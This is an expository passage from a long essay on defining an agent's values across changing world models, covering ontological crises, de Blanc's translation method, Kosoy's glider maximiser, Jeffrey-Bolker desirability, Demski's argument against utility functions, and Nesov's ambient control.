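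Arbital describes a much harder case. A program might predict the images from the agent's camera by simulating a universe in which a superintelligent civilisation evolves, and giving that civilisation a reason to predict the images. To find out how much diamond there is around the camera, the utility function would have to decode the simulated universe, find the civilisation, read its thoughts and look for a concept that resembles diamond. It would then have to rely on the civilisation having worked out how much diamond there is outside the simulation.

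Designers might fix this by requiring every hypothesis to be in a language whose structure they understand, such as a network of causes and effects. The utility function could then refer to whatever causes the agent's pictures of diamonds, which it couldn't do with an arbitrary program. Arbital notes that such a language can still produce every computable sequence of observations, so the agent need not lose any ability to predict. But the simplest network that fits our world might simulate some other program, and the designers would again have to look for diamonds inside that program.

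### Whether a program can test for a happy person

In 1953 the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice published a theorem about the function a program computes, meaning which output it gives for each input. It states that if some computable functions have a property and others don't, no program can decide for every program whether the function it computes has that property. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) reproduces a standard proof, which shows that a program that could do this would solve the halting problem.

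The theorem doesn't directly cover the property of containing a happy person, because two programs can compute the same function even if only one of them simulates a person along the way. *Rice's Theorem*, an explanation on the Alignment Forum, gives the example of whether a program halts within five steps. We can check this by running the program for five steps. That doesn't contradict the theorem, because the property concerns how the program works, not which function it computes.

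However, a similar proof works for happy people, assuming that some program can simulate one:

1. Take any polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients, such as *x*<sup>2</sup> = 2*y*<sup>2</sup> + 1. A program can search for a solution by trying all combinations of whole numbers, and this search contains nobody.
2. Write a second program that carries out the same search and, if it finds a solution, simulates a happy person. This program's run contains a happy person exactly when the equation has a solution.
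3. In 1970 Yuri Matiyasevich completed a proof that no program can decide, for every such equation, whether it has a solution. A general test for happy people would do this, so no such test exists.

Several weaker tests are still possible. *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (2024) stresses that Rice's theorem rules out a program that answers correctly for every function, but not one that answers correctly for a particular function. Engineers can also choose programs that are easy to check. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, argue that no general test can show whether an arbitrary AI model meets a given standard, but that developers can build models that provably meet it from parts that provably do.

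A test may also leave some cases undecided. Yudkowsky's *Nonperson predicate* describes a test for AI developers who want to avoid creating people by accident when a system simulates human behaviour. It returns either "Definitely not a person" or "Don't know". It may return "Don't know" even for a pocket calculator, but it must never return "Definitely not a person" for a program that is a person. Such a test would help avoid harm, but it isn't enough for a utility function, which also has to assign value to the people who do exist.

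For human values, the more important limitation is that the proof depends on the possibility of waiting forever. Suppose a computable rule could recognise a happy person in any finite stretch of history. A program could then run a world and report the first time the rule applied. It might wait forever if no happy person ever appeared, as in the button example, but this is a problem for premise 3. The proof no longer applies if a person's utility function is continuous, because finite stretches of history are then enough. Premise 5 requires the rule for finite stretches, and Rice's theorem has no bearing on whether such a rule exists or how anyone could find it.

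### De Blanc's translation method

Translating values between two particular descriptions of the world might be easier than defining them for every program at once. In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, de Blanc (2011) proposed a method for translating them. An agent has a utility for each state of its old model, and it adopts a more accurate model whose states don't have utilities yet.

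Both models have finitely many hidden states. At each step the agent acts, and the model moves to a new state with probabilities that depend on the action and the previous state. The agent then receives an observation whose probability depends on the new state. The agent's possible actions and observations are the same in both models. De Blanc's method has three steps:

1. Look for a map φ that gives each new state a probability distribution over old states, and a second map ψ that does the same in the opposite direction.
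2. Choose the maps so that actions have matching effects. Start with a new state, translate it into old states with φ, predict the effect of an action with the old model, and translate the result back with ψ. This should agree with the new model's own prediction. The same should hold in the opposite direction, and translated states should lead to the same observations.
3. Give each new state the average utility of the old states that φ assigns to it, weighted by their probabilities.

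Let *T*<sub>0</sub><sup>*x*</sup> and *T*<sub>1</sub><sup>*x*</sup> be the matrices of probabilities for action *x* in the old and new models, and let *A*<sub>0</sub> and *A*<sub>1</sub> be the matrices for observations. The second step then amounts to minimising

$$\sum_x\Big[D(T_1^x\,\|\,\psi T_0^x\varphi)+D(T_0^x\,\|\,\varphi T_1^x\psi)\Big]+D(A_1\,\|\,A_0\varphi)+D(A_0\,\|\,A_1\psi)$$

Here *D* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, summed over the starting states. It is zero if a translated prediction is exactly right, and it grows as the translation gives less probability to what the model itself predicts.

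De Blanc tried the method on an agent in a corridor. The agent believes the corridor has four cells. It can step left or right, and it can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or in between. It wants to stand at the right end, so that cell has a utility of 1 and the others have 0. The agent then learns the corridor has five cells. De Blanc's program started with random maps and improved them in small steps. The second column of the table shows the best map from ten runs. The last column shows the result of applying the same map to a different agent, which gives the old cells utilities of 0, 1, 2 and 3 from left to right.

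| New cell | Old cell | Utility of standing at the right end | Utility of being further right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, with a probability of about half each | 0 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 3 |

The first agent still wants to stand at the right end, as expected. The translation isn't exact, because a four-cell model can't fully reproduce a five-cell one. If the agent steps right from the middle cell, it arrives in cell 4, but predicting the move through the old model gives that cell a probability of only 36%. This doesn't affect the goal, because the agent can see whether it is at an end of the corridor.

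### Where the translation fails

The method can't choose between two states if nothing the agent does or sees distinguishes them. Suppose the old model has two states, "Ana has the loaf" and "Ben has the loaf". The agent can leave the loaf where it is or pass it to the other person, but it can't see either person. The new model describes the same room as one of two arrangements of particles, X and Y. Passing the loaf turns X into Y and Y into X.

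If φ translates X as Ana having the loaf and Y as Ben having it, every prediction is exactly right. The same is true if φ swaps the two translations, so both maps have a perfect score of zero. An agent that wants Ana to eat and believes the room is in state X leaves the loaf under the first map and passes it under the second. We can't use the states' names to choose between the maps, because de Blanc required the map to depend only on the structure of the models, not on the labels of their states.

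Things that people value differently can also play the same role in a model. Suppose the old model distinguishes only between a cheerful villager and a sad one, and the agent talks to the villager by radio. In the new model, the voice might come from a machine. A machine that sounds cheerful produces the same observations as a cheerful villager, so the natural map gives it the same utility. The agent would then be content to replace the villager with the machine. The map preserves everything the old model could predict, but the old model didn't include the difference between a villager and a machine, which people care about.

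Even a good map can't supply preferences about details that the old model left out. An agent might believe that a road has ten positions and prefer those further east. If it learns that there are a hundred, and φ maps each group of ten to one old position, the agent has no reason to walk from the 91st position to the 100th. A map whose probabilities change more gradually, as in the middle of the corridor, could avoid this, but the old utilities don't determine how gradual the change should be.

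De Blanc described the method as ad hoc and too slow for large models. A model with 100 parts that are each on or off has 2<sup>100</sup> states, and a map between two such models has 2<sup>200</sup> entries. The method doesn't cover continuous physics, new sensors or models with time steps of different lengths. It also doesn't cover most world programs, because they can use unlimited memory and so have infinitely many possible states. Soares called the paper a preliminary examination of a problem that remains open. *What's a good ontology?* (2015) likewise calls for much more work on which changes to a model should leave its answers the same.

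People usually know more about a new theory than de Blanc's method uses. Einstein's theory of relativity came with formulas that connect its quantities to the older ones, so nobody had to find the connection by comparing the two theories' predictions. People also attach words to things through examples. If the agent remembers meeting Ana and can work out which particles she was made of, it can tell whether X or Y is the state in which she has the loaf.

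Soares suggests that an AI could learn values in a similar way. It would keep the examples from which it learned what a label refers to, and reinterpret them whenever its model changed. Soares thought the approach was promising but that stating it precisely would require new ideas. A critic in the comments on Arbital's page went further, arguing that the problem comes largely from the diamond example, which leads people to write down a model of the world and point to the diamond in it. The critic argued that an agent could relearn what a programmer is under new physics by the same process it used the first time, but still thought that getting agents to care about the outside world was a real problem. Theories that attach values to the variables of a learned model develop this approach, but in them values no longer apply directly to arbitrary programs.

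### The glider maximiser

*Anatomy of Multiversal Utility Functions* keeps that idea and defines a utility function for every possible universe. Vanessa Kosoy begins with an agent that lives in the Game of Life and wants as many gliders as possible in the region it can influence. Gliders have an exact definition there, so this goal is easy to state. Kosoy then extends the agent's values to universes with any other physics.

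A fixed code translates the string of 0s and 1s that represents each universe, *x*, into a history of a grid of cells, whether or not the cells obey the rules of the Game of Life. The agent's utility function has the form

$$U(x)=\sum_t \beta^t\,(G_t-\gamma B_t)$$

where *G*<sub>*t*</sub> is the number of gliders at time *t* among the cells that obey the rules, and *B*<sub>*t*</sub> is the number of cells in the region that break them. The constant β discounts later times, and γ sets the penalty for each cell that breaks the rules. A random string does badly, because about half its cells break the rules at every step.

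A commenter asked how this function could recognise a Game of Life running on someone's computer. The string for our physical universe probably looks like noise when the code translates it into a grid. Kosoy answered that the function doesn't have to recognise anything in that string, because the universal prior also contains a longer program that simulates our physics, finds the computer, reads the cells from its memory and outputs them in the right format. The agent cares about this program's output, and its actions affect that output because the program simulates the agent too.

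How much the agent cares about a game therefore depends on how many instructions it takes to find the game. If a program needs 300 bits to locate and read the cells on one laptop and 310 bits for those on another, the game on the second laptop matters to the agent about a thousandth as much.

*A way of specifying utility functions for UDT* uses the universal prior in a similar way, because it is hard to recognise people or paperclips in the record of everything a physics program does. In its example, an agent tries to raise the prior probability of a string describing the shape of a paperclip. The agent might rebuild the world to look like a paperclip from as many points of view as possible. The post warns against using the method to produce happy brains, because many other human values would be lost.

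### An innate model of people

Kosoy suggests that human values have the same form as the glider maximiser's, with a model of reality in place of the Game of Life. People are born with this model or acquire it in early childhood, and it describes the world mostly in terms of people, their emotions and how they treat each other. A person then values anything that a short program can translate into these terms. This includes ordinary humans and whole brain emulations, which are computer simulations of particular brains. Kosoy compares the result to the novelist Greg Egan's "dust theory", in which a mind exists wherever scattered events can be interpreted as forming one.

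A commenter objected that physics and gliders are at different levels of description. If the code has to find gliders in physics, nearly all the difficulty is in the code. If the search for short programs has to find them, it will probably find programs that describe only physics. Even if some programs also contained higher-level objects, those might not be the objects people think in terms of. The commenter added that a cosmic ray can change a cell in a real computer's memory, so the cells there don't always obey the rules.

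Kosoy replied that the objection treats the string as a series of observations that the agent has to explain. In Kosoy's theory, every program that outputs gliders in the right format counts, including those that simulate physics and then translate it. The theory also allows occasional errors, since each cell that breaks the rules reduces the utility by only a limited amount.

This is a good defence of the glider maximiser, but human values are harder. The rules of the Game of Life are exact, while an innate model of people is at best a rough theory that real people often contradict. Simple characters in a computer game could fit it better than real people do, so a function that rewards a close fit might score the characters higher. Soares describes a similar failure in a proposal to train a system to recognise happiness from faces, voices and body language. The system's goal would favour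 producing huge numbers of easily made machines that imitate happy people.

Another objection is that a suitable decoder can turn any noise into people. Kosoy's theory has an answer to the simplest version. To turn 1,000 random bits into a chosen pattern of 1,000 cells, a decoder generally has to store about 1,000 bits of corrections, which reduces its weight by a factor of about 2<sup>1000</sup>. A much shorter program could ignore the noise and run the Game of Life by itself, but that program's output is the same whatever the agent does, so it doesn't affect the agent's choices.

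Programs that use only a little information from the physical world are more troublesome. One such program simulates our physics, checks whether a certain lamp is on, and outputs a grid full of gliders if it is. This could take fewer instructions than finding a game in a laptop's memory. Another program does the same if the lamp is off. The two would cancel out if they had equal weights, but if the first is one bit shorter, it has twice the weight, and the agent has a reason to keep the lamp on.

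Kosoy could accept this, because on this view the first program is also a universe, and the gliders in it are as real as any others. The view is less plausible as an account of human values, because hardly anyone would leave a lamp on because some program simulates happy villages only when that lamp is lit. Kosoy's later theory, infra-Bayesian physicalism, instead assigns value to the computations that the physical world runs.

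The commenter who raised the objection about levels proposed another way to locate gliders, which is to give every hypothesis access to a ready-made simulator of the Game of Life. If a hypothesis can predict the world in fewer instructions by using the simulator, how it uses the simulator shows where the game is. But a hypothesis can also include its own simulator with few extra instructions, especially if the real game differs slightly from the ready-made one. The commenter suggested making the ready-made simulator faster to use, but acknowledged that this had serious flaws.

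It is also unclear how long the decoders would have to be. In the comments on *A way of specifying utility functions for UDT*, one commenter thought that a relatively short program could find the contents of a computer's memory in a complete description of the particles. Another suspected that the instructions for finding the memory would often be longer than the descriptions of the universe and the memory's contents combined. A commenter suggested testing this by running a computer built inside the Game of Life and trying to read its memory from the raw data. The question is even harder when the decoder has to find what people care about, because nobody has a complete description of what it should output.

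### Ontological crises in people

Wei Dai's *Ontological Crisis in Humans* (2012) considers whether people also face de Blanc's problem. Dai imagines a robot that collects spare change around a house. Its model of the world contains coins, furniture, people and pets, and its utility function is defined over these objects. A prankster replaces the model with one based on particle physics. The utility function no longer receives the inputs it needs, and the robot crashes.

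Dai argues that people's everyday models resemble the robot's. These models treat oneself, other people and "Dumb Matter" as basic kinds of things, and they treat a person's pain almost like a label attached to that person. A list of particles and their velocities has no such labels. Being selfish is easy in the everyday model because one object is already marked as oneself.

Most people learn some physics without such a crisis. One commenter remarked that knowing apples are made of atoms doesn't make them harder to eat. Dai thinks this is because people keep their everyday model and utility function and add rules that use physics where it helps with predictions, so they never have to decide which movements of particles are pain. Dai doubts this would work in a future where people have many copies of themselves or merge into group minds. A commenter gave the example of someone who wants everyone's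 views to count equally and then has to decide how to count the views of people who exist as computer programs.

Another commenter thought that everyday values already refer to the physical world. A person's senses and brain produce an everyday model of the world, and the person then makes a judgement based on that model. Together, these two steps assign a judgement to each physical situation. This gives a definite function wherever the person is present to judge. But the function evaluates how the world appears to the person, so it gives a convincing fake the same value as the real thing. It is also unclear how to apply it to programs that contain nothing like a human brain.

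The difficulty depends on what happens to the old concept. In *Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents*, Pärnpuu (2016) argues that ontology identification is several separate problems, some much easier than others. The new model may only describe the same things in more detail, as when physicists discovered the parts of the atom. It may allow many different arrangements to count as the same thing, or it may have no terms in common with the old one. A goal can also turn out to be about something that doesn't exist, as when someone wants to find their sister but has no sister.

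Pärnpuu compares an ontological crisis to the loss of faith of a Christian who may go on helping the poor, but for a new reason. Dai doesn't regard this as a severe crisis, if it is one at all, because a world of people and matter is much like a world of gods, people and matter. A model that contains only particles differs far more from both. But a commenter on Dai's post noted that it may be harder to learn that something you value isn't real than to learn that it consists of smaller parts.

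Examples can also make the problem look easier than it is. *Ontological Crises* (2018) observes that writers usually choose cases where the resolution people would want is fairly obvious. For instance, almost everyone would agree that carbon atoms are atoms with six protons in their nuclei. Arbital mentions a less obvious case, carbon-14, which has two more neutrons than the most common kind of carbon but forms the same chemical bonds. An agent that learned to value diamond before anyone knew about neutrons has to decide whether carbon-14 counts, because its old goal doesn't specify this.

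Arbital compares this to asking whether chimpanzees are people in the moral sense. Chimpanzees share some human abilities, such as planning and perhaps empathy, but not language with the structure of human language. Even someone who knew everything about chimpanzee brains would still have to decide how much to care about chimpanzees. De Blanc's method would translate a chimpanzee into some mixture of "person" and "not a person". If the mixture were half and half, the chimpanzee would get half a person's utility, as though the agent were unsure what it was looking at, even though the question is about values and more observation wouldn't answer it.

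Dai considers the possibility that there is no principled way to translate human values into a physical model. Evolution built people's everyday models piece by piece, so the concepts in them may not extend to cases our ancestors never met. A commenter replied that the problem has too many solutions rather than none, since many translations would agree about familiar cases. Both could be right if many translations fit everything a person thinks about familiar cases and no fact about the person makes one of them correct.

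In that case a set of utility functions would represent the person's values better than a single function. Suppose two functions both count a thriving human as 1, but the first counts a thriving chimpanzee as 0 and the second counts it as 0.5. Both rank ten humans above nine. But the first ranks ten humans above a group of nine humans and four chimpanzees, and the second ranks them below it, because the mixed group is worth 9 under the first function and 11 under the second. Someone whose concept of a person doesn't settle how much a chimpanzee counts has no ranking of these two groups.

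Reflection may fill some of these gaps, as it has for people who came to care about animals after learning more about them. But most world programs have unfamiliar physics, and anything like a mind in them may have no clear boundaries or no counterpart to pleasure and pain. A utility function over every program would have to assign a number to each of these worlds, including many that no human could understand well enough to have an opinion about.

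## Valuing propositions instead of complete worlds

People have opinions about statements such as "Ana recovers from her illness" or "the harvest fails", but hardly anyone has an opinion about a complete world. In the 1960s the philosopher Richard Jeffrey built a decision theory on opinions about statements, and the mathematician Ethan Bolker worked out its axioms. The theory assigns value to propositions, which are true-or-false claims that can leave almost everything about the world unspecified.

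### The averaging rule

Jeffrey gave each proposition a probability and a desirability, which measures how welcome the news would be that the proposition is true. If *A* and *B* cannot both be true, the desirability *V* of "*A* or *B*" is

$$V(A\text{ or }B)=\frac{P(A)V(A)+P(B)V(B)}{P(A)+P(B)}$$

This is an average, weighted by how likely *A* and *B* are if one of them is true.

Broome (1990), in *Bolker-Jeffrey Expected Utility Theory and Axiomatic Utilitarianism*, gives the example of a swim with friends, in which the swimmer might get cramp and drown. Suppose drowning has a desirability of −1,000, getting cramp and surviving has 0, and 1% of swimmers with cramp drown. Getting cramp then has a desirability of 0.99 × 0 + 0.01 × (−1,000) = −10. If a swim without cramp has a desirability of 10 and the chance of cramp is 1%, the swim has a desirability of 0.99 × 10 + 0.01 × (−10) = 9.8.

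The figure for drowning is an average too, because it covers many ways of drowning, with different consequences for the swimmer's family. Under Bolker's axioms, every possible proposition splits into more specific ones, so no proposition describes a complete world. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* justifies this assumption by pointing out that any proposition can be split in two according to how a coin would land if someone tossed it.

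In the theories of the earlier sections, the agent starts with utilities for complete histories and derives expected utilities from them. Jeffrey's theory has only one kind of value, and the averaging rule requires the values of coarse and detailed propositions to be consistent. Philosophers often treat a proposition as the set of possible worlds in which it is true. This also works in Jeffrey's theory, but no single world receives a value. Bolker points out in *An Existence Theorem for The Logic of Decision* that averaging makes sense even for propositions that are not sets, such as those in some axiomatic versions of quantum mechanics.

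### What preferences among propositions determine

Bolker proved that suitable preferences among propositions have a probability function and a desirability function that fit the averaging rule. The preferences must be complete, transitive and continuous, and they must meet two further conditions:

- Averaging: if *A* is better than *B* and they cannot both be true, "*A* or *B*" ranks strictly between them.
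- Impartiality: a certain test for equal probability always gives the same answer. Suppose *A* and *B* are equally good and *C* is better. If *A* were more likely than *B*, "*A* or *C*" would be worse than "*B* or *C*", because it would leave a smaller chance of *C*. Someone who is indifferent between the two must therefore find *A* and *B* equally likely, and the result must not depend on which *C* they use.

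As Broome notes, averaging is much weaker than von Neumann and Morgenstern's independence axiom, because propositions keep their own probabilities when they combine. Leonard Savage's theory requires a person to have preferences among all possible ways of assigning outcomes to events. *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory* gives the example of an act that leads to nuclear war if it rains and to an alien attack if it doesn't. Jeffrey's theory doesn't require people to rank such artificial gambles, and it lets them leave out whatever they think impossible.

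With fewer comparisons to go on, preferences determine less about a person's beliefs. Set the zero at the desirability of something certain, such as "it will rain or it won't", and suppose Ana and Ben assign these numbers:

| | Probability (Ana) | Desirability (Ana) | Probability (Ben) | Desirability (Ben) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good harvest | 0.5 | 1 | 0.75 | 2/3 |
| Bad harvest | 0.5 | −1 | 0.25 | −2 |

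Ben's probabilities are Ana's multiplied by 1 + *V*/2, where *V* is the desirability Ana assigns to the proposition, and his desirabilities are Ana's divided by the same factor. If this holds for every proposition, and all of Ana's desirabilities are above −2, Ana and Ben rank all propositions in the same order. Probability times desirability is the same for both, 0.5 for a good harvest and −0.5 for a bad one. Dai's suggestion that the weights on worlds measure how much an agent cares about each world led to the same ambiguity.

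The ambiguity disappears if desirability has neither an upper nor a lower limit. Savage's theory excludes unlimited values because it lets anyone combine ever larger prizes into a gamble of infinite value. In Jeffrey's theory, a prize keeps the probability the person actually gives it, so unlimited values are possible. However, de Blanc's theorem shows that they cannot be combined with the universal prior.

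### Value and choice

Desirability can be a poor guide to action. Broome describes a person who plays a game against a twin who thinks in much the same way. If both act nicely, each gets 5, and if both act nastily, each gets 1. If only one is nasty, that twin gets 7 and the other gets 0. Suppose there is a 90% chance that the twins act alike. Acting nicely then has a desirability of 0.9 × 5 = 4.5, and acting nastily has 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 7 = 1.6. Yet a player gets more by acting nastily, whatever the other twin does.

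Broome responds by treating the theory as an account of how good things are and leaving the question of what to do to another theory. It would be good news for someone to learn that they will act nicely, even if they think doing so is irrational. This defence is enough for premise 1, which is about how people rank outcomes.

Leaving out impossible propositions creates another difficulty, which a commenter on *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory* raised using counterfactual mugging. An agent that has seen the coin land heads gives "tails" a probability of zero, so it no longer ranks that proposition and has no reason to pay the $100. An updateless agent still cares about what happens if the coin lands tails, and Jeffrey's theory can express this only by ranking policies from the agent's perspective before the toss.

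### Demski's argument

In *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions*, Abram Demski uses Jeffrey's theory to reject each part of the "reductive utility" view.

On that view, beliefs are about complete physical configurations of the universe. Demski starts instead from the agent, which infers both chairs and quarks from its experience, so a theory of its beliefs need not treat quarks as more basic. Demski added in the comments that nobody finishes imagining a world, because they can always add another fact. For example, people added quarks to their picture of the world without having to revise the rest of it.

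The reductive view also makes utility a function of these configurations, so the function has to detect beauty and consciousness in an arrangement of particles. Anyone who knew all the physical facts would also be certain how good the world was. Demski would instead assign values directly to propositions about beauty. Demski finds it hard to believe that humans have a utility function, even approximately, but much easier to believe that they have expectations about propositions.

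Finally, the function has to be computable, supposedly because an agent could not use it otherwise. Demski replies that an agent only needs to calculate its current expectations and revise them as it learns more. A commenter gives the example of a general who can't calculate the chance of winning a war but can often tell which of two actions makes victory more likely.

Demski later conceded that the post had set up a false dichotomy by tying these points together. Someone can accept propositions as the objects of belief and still think that a utility function on worlds exists. Any utility function on worlds, together with probabilities, gives every proposition an expected utility that obeys the averaging rule. Demski claims that the reverse can fail for computable values, because a program may be able to compute the value of every proposition an agent considers even though no program computes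 a matching utility function on worlds.

### The button again

Demski illustrates this with the uncomputable button example, with values of 10 for pressing and −10 for never pressing. Suppose the agent gives "never" a probability of 0.2, and the day of pressing otherwise follows a fair coin. Day 1 then has a probability of 0.4, day 2 has 0.2, day 3 has 0.1, and so on. After three days without a press, the remaining days have a total probability of 0.1 and "never" still has 0.2, so the chance of "never" is 0.2/0.3, or 2/3. The averaging rule gives

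$$V=\frac{0.1\times 10+0.2\times(-10)}{0.1+0.2}\approx-3.3$$

| Days without a press | Chance of "never" | Value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2 | 6 |
| 1 | 0.33 | 3.3 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.67 | −3.3 |
| 10 | 0.996 | −9.9 |

A program can extend this table to any length without determining whether the agent ever presses the button. The value approaches −10 as the agent keeps waiting and jumps to 10 if it presses. The old utility function is still the limit of these values, but the agent never needs to calculate that limit. Pressing now is worth more than any entry in the table, so the agent presses at once.

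### Values under logical induction

These sums were easy because the agent's beliefs were simple. Real agents often can't work out what their own beliefs imply, so Demski prefers a version of the theory that uses logical induction.

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen et al., 2016) describes an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and improves them as it computes. It treats each probability as the price of a share that pays $1 if the statement is true, and sets prices so that no efficient trading strategy with limited risk can make unlimited profits. For instance, if the algorithm has no quick way to work out a distant digit of π, it learns to give a probability of about 10% to the claim that the digit is a 7.

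Demski replaces the utility function with a logically uncertain variable, a quantity defined as a single number that the agent may not know. If utility lies between 0 and 1, the algorithm can estimate it by averaging the prices of the statements that utility exceeds 0, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75. If those prices are 1, 0.8, 0.4 and 0.2, the estimate is 0.6. The algorithm uses finer steps over time, and Garrabrant and colleagues prove that such estimates converge.

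Trading also enforces the averaging rule. Suppose an agent thinks good and bad harvests are equally likely, and expects a utility of 0.8 after a good one and 0.2 after a bad one. Its overall estimate should be 0.5, but it is 0.7. For $0.70, a trader sells the agent a contract that pays the utility in dollars whatever the harvest. The trader then buys one contract that pays the utility only after a good harvest, for $0.40, and another that pays it only after a bad harvest, for $0.10. The payouts cancel, and the trader keeps $0.20. If the agent kept making this mistake, the trader's profits would grow without limit, so a logical inductor has to stop making it.

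The trader makes this profit without knowing anything about the utility, so an agent with thoroughly bad values could pass every such test of coherence. Demski expects information about what the agent should value to come from many kinds of feedback, including people's abstract judgements about what is good. Garrabrant and colleagues also call their algorithm impractical and point out that it doesn't make decisions.

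Coherence doesn't prevent endless procrastination either. Suppose pressing the button today is worth 5 and never pressing it is worth −10. The agent thinks there is a 90% chance that it will press on some later day, when pressing is worth 10, and a 10% chance that it never will. Waiting is worth 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−10) = 8, so the agent waits, and the next day it may reason the same way.

With the coin-toss beliefs in the table, its confidence in a later press would have faded, because the probability of pressing "some day" is then the sum of the probabilities of the individual days, and each passing day removes part of that sum. A logical inductor doesn't have to follow this rule for infinite sums. For each day it considers, it can become almost certain that it won't press that day, and still give "some day" a probability of 90%. Demski compares this to believing in nonstandard numbers, which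 are larger than every ordinary whole number but cause no logical contradiction.

### Kosoy's random program

Vanessa Kosoy reviewed *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions* and asked how often an uncomputable utility function has computable expectations. In Kosoy's counterexample, someone picks a program at random by tossing a coin for each bit, and a machine presses the button on day *n* if the program halts after *n* steps. The probability of a press on day *n* is computable because the chosen program can read at most *n* bits in *n* steps, which leaves finitely many cases to run.

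The probability that the machine ever presses the button is the probability that a random program halts, called Chaitin's constant, Ω. The expected utility is 10Ω − 10(1 − Ω) = 20Ω − 10, so a program that computed it could also compute Ω and solve the halting problem. For example, someone who knew that Ω lies between 0.625 and 0.75 could run all programs in parallel until those that had halted had a total probability of at least 0.625. Any programs that halted later would have a total probability of less than 0.125. A 3-bit program has a probability of exactly 0.125, so any 3-bit program still running would never halt. More digits of Ω would settle whether longer programs halt.

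The counterexample shows that switching from histories to propositions makes values computable only for some beliefs. A logical inductor's daily estimates of Ω would still converge, but to the wrong number. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the probability of a statement never settles at 0 unless the agent's axioms refute it. Some programs run forever even though this can't be proved from those axioms. The inductor always leaves some chance that these programs will halt, so its estimates of Ω end up too high.

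Kosoy's random program is artificial, and the machine's behaviour doesn't depend on anything the agent does. However, the universal prior is based on random programs, so an agent that gives some probability to every computable world will have beliefs of this kind. Demski's approach helps most with agents that have simpler beliefs, as people presumably do.

### Whether a coarser utility function is enough

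Kosoy agreed that values shouldn't depend on the agent knowing the right physics, but thought Jeffrey's theory offered only a hint of a solution. A complete theory would have to specify the language of the propositions and how their desirability changes with observations, and then prove that agents that follow it do well. Demski hoped that logical induction would supply this, but had not shown that it does.

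Kosoy also thought the change was unnecessary, and cited infra-Bayesian physicalism as a theory that handles the problem while keeping a utility function. More generally, Kosoy would define the utility function on a coarse description of the world, like the innate model of people in the previous section. An agent that learned about atoms would use that knowledge to predict what happens to people, and its utility function would stay the same. Kosoy thought people clearly have something like this utility function, even though nobody could write it down.

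Demski doubted that one description of the world covers everything people value. Someone might want beautiful things to exist even if nobody ever sees them, and it is unclear which objects this value is about. Kosoy could make sense of valuing wild nature if nature is part of a person's innate picture of the world, but not of valuing something much more abstract. Demski also described a person who sees the world partly as a classical economist and partly as a hippie. The two views mostly concern different things, so combining their values takes philosophical work, and Demski saw no reason to assume that this work ever finishes. Kosoy considered the resulting changes in values to be facts about the particular person, which an AI would have to learn and which no mathematical principle of rationality should be expected to predict.

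If Ana's reflection would eventually settle on one description, Kosoy's utility function could represent the result, and Jeffrey's theory would add little except convenience. If her reflection would never settle, Jeffrey's theory can represent what she values at each stage, but it doesn't determine which stage should come next.

### Refining a value

*Learning the Value of Value Learning* (London and Mohseni, 2025) extends Jeffrey's theory to people who are still working out what they value. In its example, an arborist and a baker both want the same rare orange. At first, each sees only a choice between dividing it and fighting over it. On reflection, they realize that the arborist mainly wants the seeds and the baker wants the rind, so "divide the orange" splits into more specific options, one of which gives both what they want.

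London and Mohseni propose that the value someone gives an option now should equal the average value they expect it to have after reflection. Suppose an arborist values dividing an orange at 5 and expects to discover two equally likely ways of dividing it, one worth 8 and the other worth 2. The average is 5, as the principle requires. But after reflection the arborist can choose the better division and get 8. London and Mohseni prove that refining one's best option always has a positive expected value if reflection uses no resources and the finer options might differ in value. If each round of reflection uses resources and the gains shrink, the person should stop when the next gain is worth less than the resources needed to get it.

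Refinement can also resolve a choice between values that a person can't compare. Someone torn between honesty and compassion might realise that they can tell the truth in a way that is both more honest and kinder than staying silent. They can then choose that option without deciding how much compassion a given amount of honesty is worth. If reflection reveals no such option, the gap in their ranking remains.

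The principle supplies part of the rule for changing values that Kosoy found missing. Under it, a person must not expect reflection to raise the value they place on an option. London and Mohseni compare real people with an ideal agent that has already considered every distinction and has a value for each, which is the kind of endpoint Demski doubted. But a person without such an endpoint could still follow the principle, because it refers only to their present values and what they expect from the next round of reflection.

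## Valuing mathematical facts and running computations

Preferring one mathematical fact to another can make sense if an agent's choice is itself the output of a program, because some mathematical truths then depend on that choice. This holds even though mathematics alone decides, for example, whether a particular program outputs 7.

### How a choice settles a logical fact

In *Controlling Constant Programs* (2010), Vladimir Nesov explains this with Newcomb's problem. An agent can take a closed box, or take both the closed box and an open one that contains $1,000. A reliable predictor has put $1,000,000 in the closed box if it predicted that the agent would take only that box, and nothing otherwise. The following program, adapted from one by Vladimir Slepnev, describes the whole situation:

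```
def world():
    closed_box = 0 if predictor() == 2 else 1000000
    open_box = 1000 if agent() == 2 else 0
    return closed_box + open_box
```

The agent outputs 1 to take only the closed box and 2 to take both. The predictor is a different program that always gives the same answer as the agent.

The program `world()` takes no input, so its output is as fixed as the value of 7 × 9. The agent can't simply look this output up, because it depends on a decision the agent hasn't made yet. But the agent can prove two statements from the code:

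- If `agent()` is 1, `world()` is 1,000,000.
- If `agent()` is 2, `world()` is 1,000.

Nesov calls this pair a "moral argument" for returning 1. The agent returns 1, and `world()` outputs 1,000,000. The output was always 1,000,000, but it has that value because of how the agent chooses. An agent that thought it controlled only the line containing `agent()` would take both boxes and get $1,000.

One of the two statements has a false premise, and in logic a false premise implies everything. If the agent could prove in advance that it won't return 2, it could also prove that returning 2 makes `world()` output a trillion, and it would then return 2. As a remedy, commenters discuss making the agent take any action as soon as it proves that it won't take it. Such a proof would then be wrong, so an agent that reasons correctly never finds one.

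### Preference as a definition

Nesov generalised the idea in *Notion of Preference in Ambient Control* (2010), where a preference is a definition of a single quantity, the actual utility, which the agent tries to maximise. The definition can be a program like `world()` or a set of axioms.

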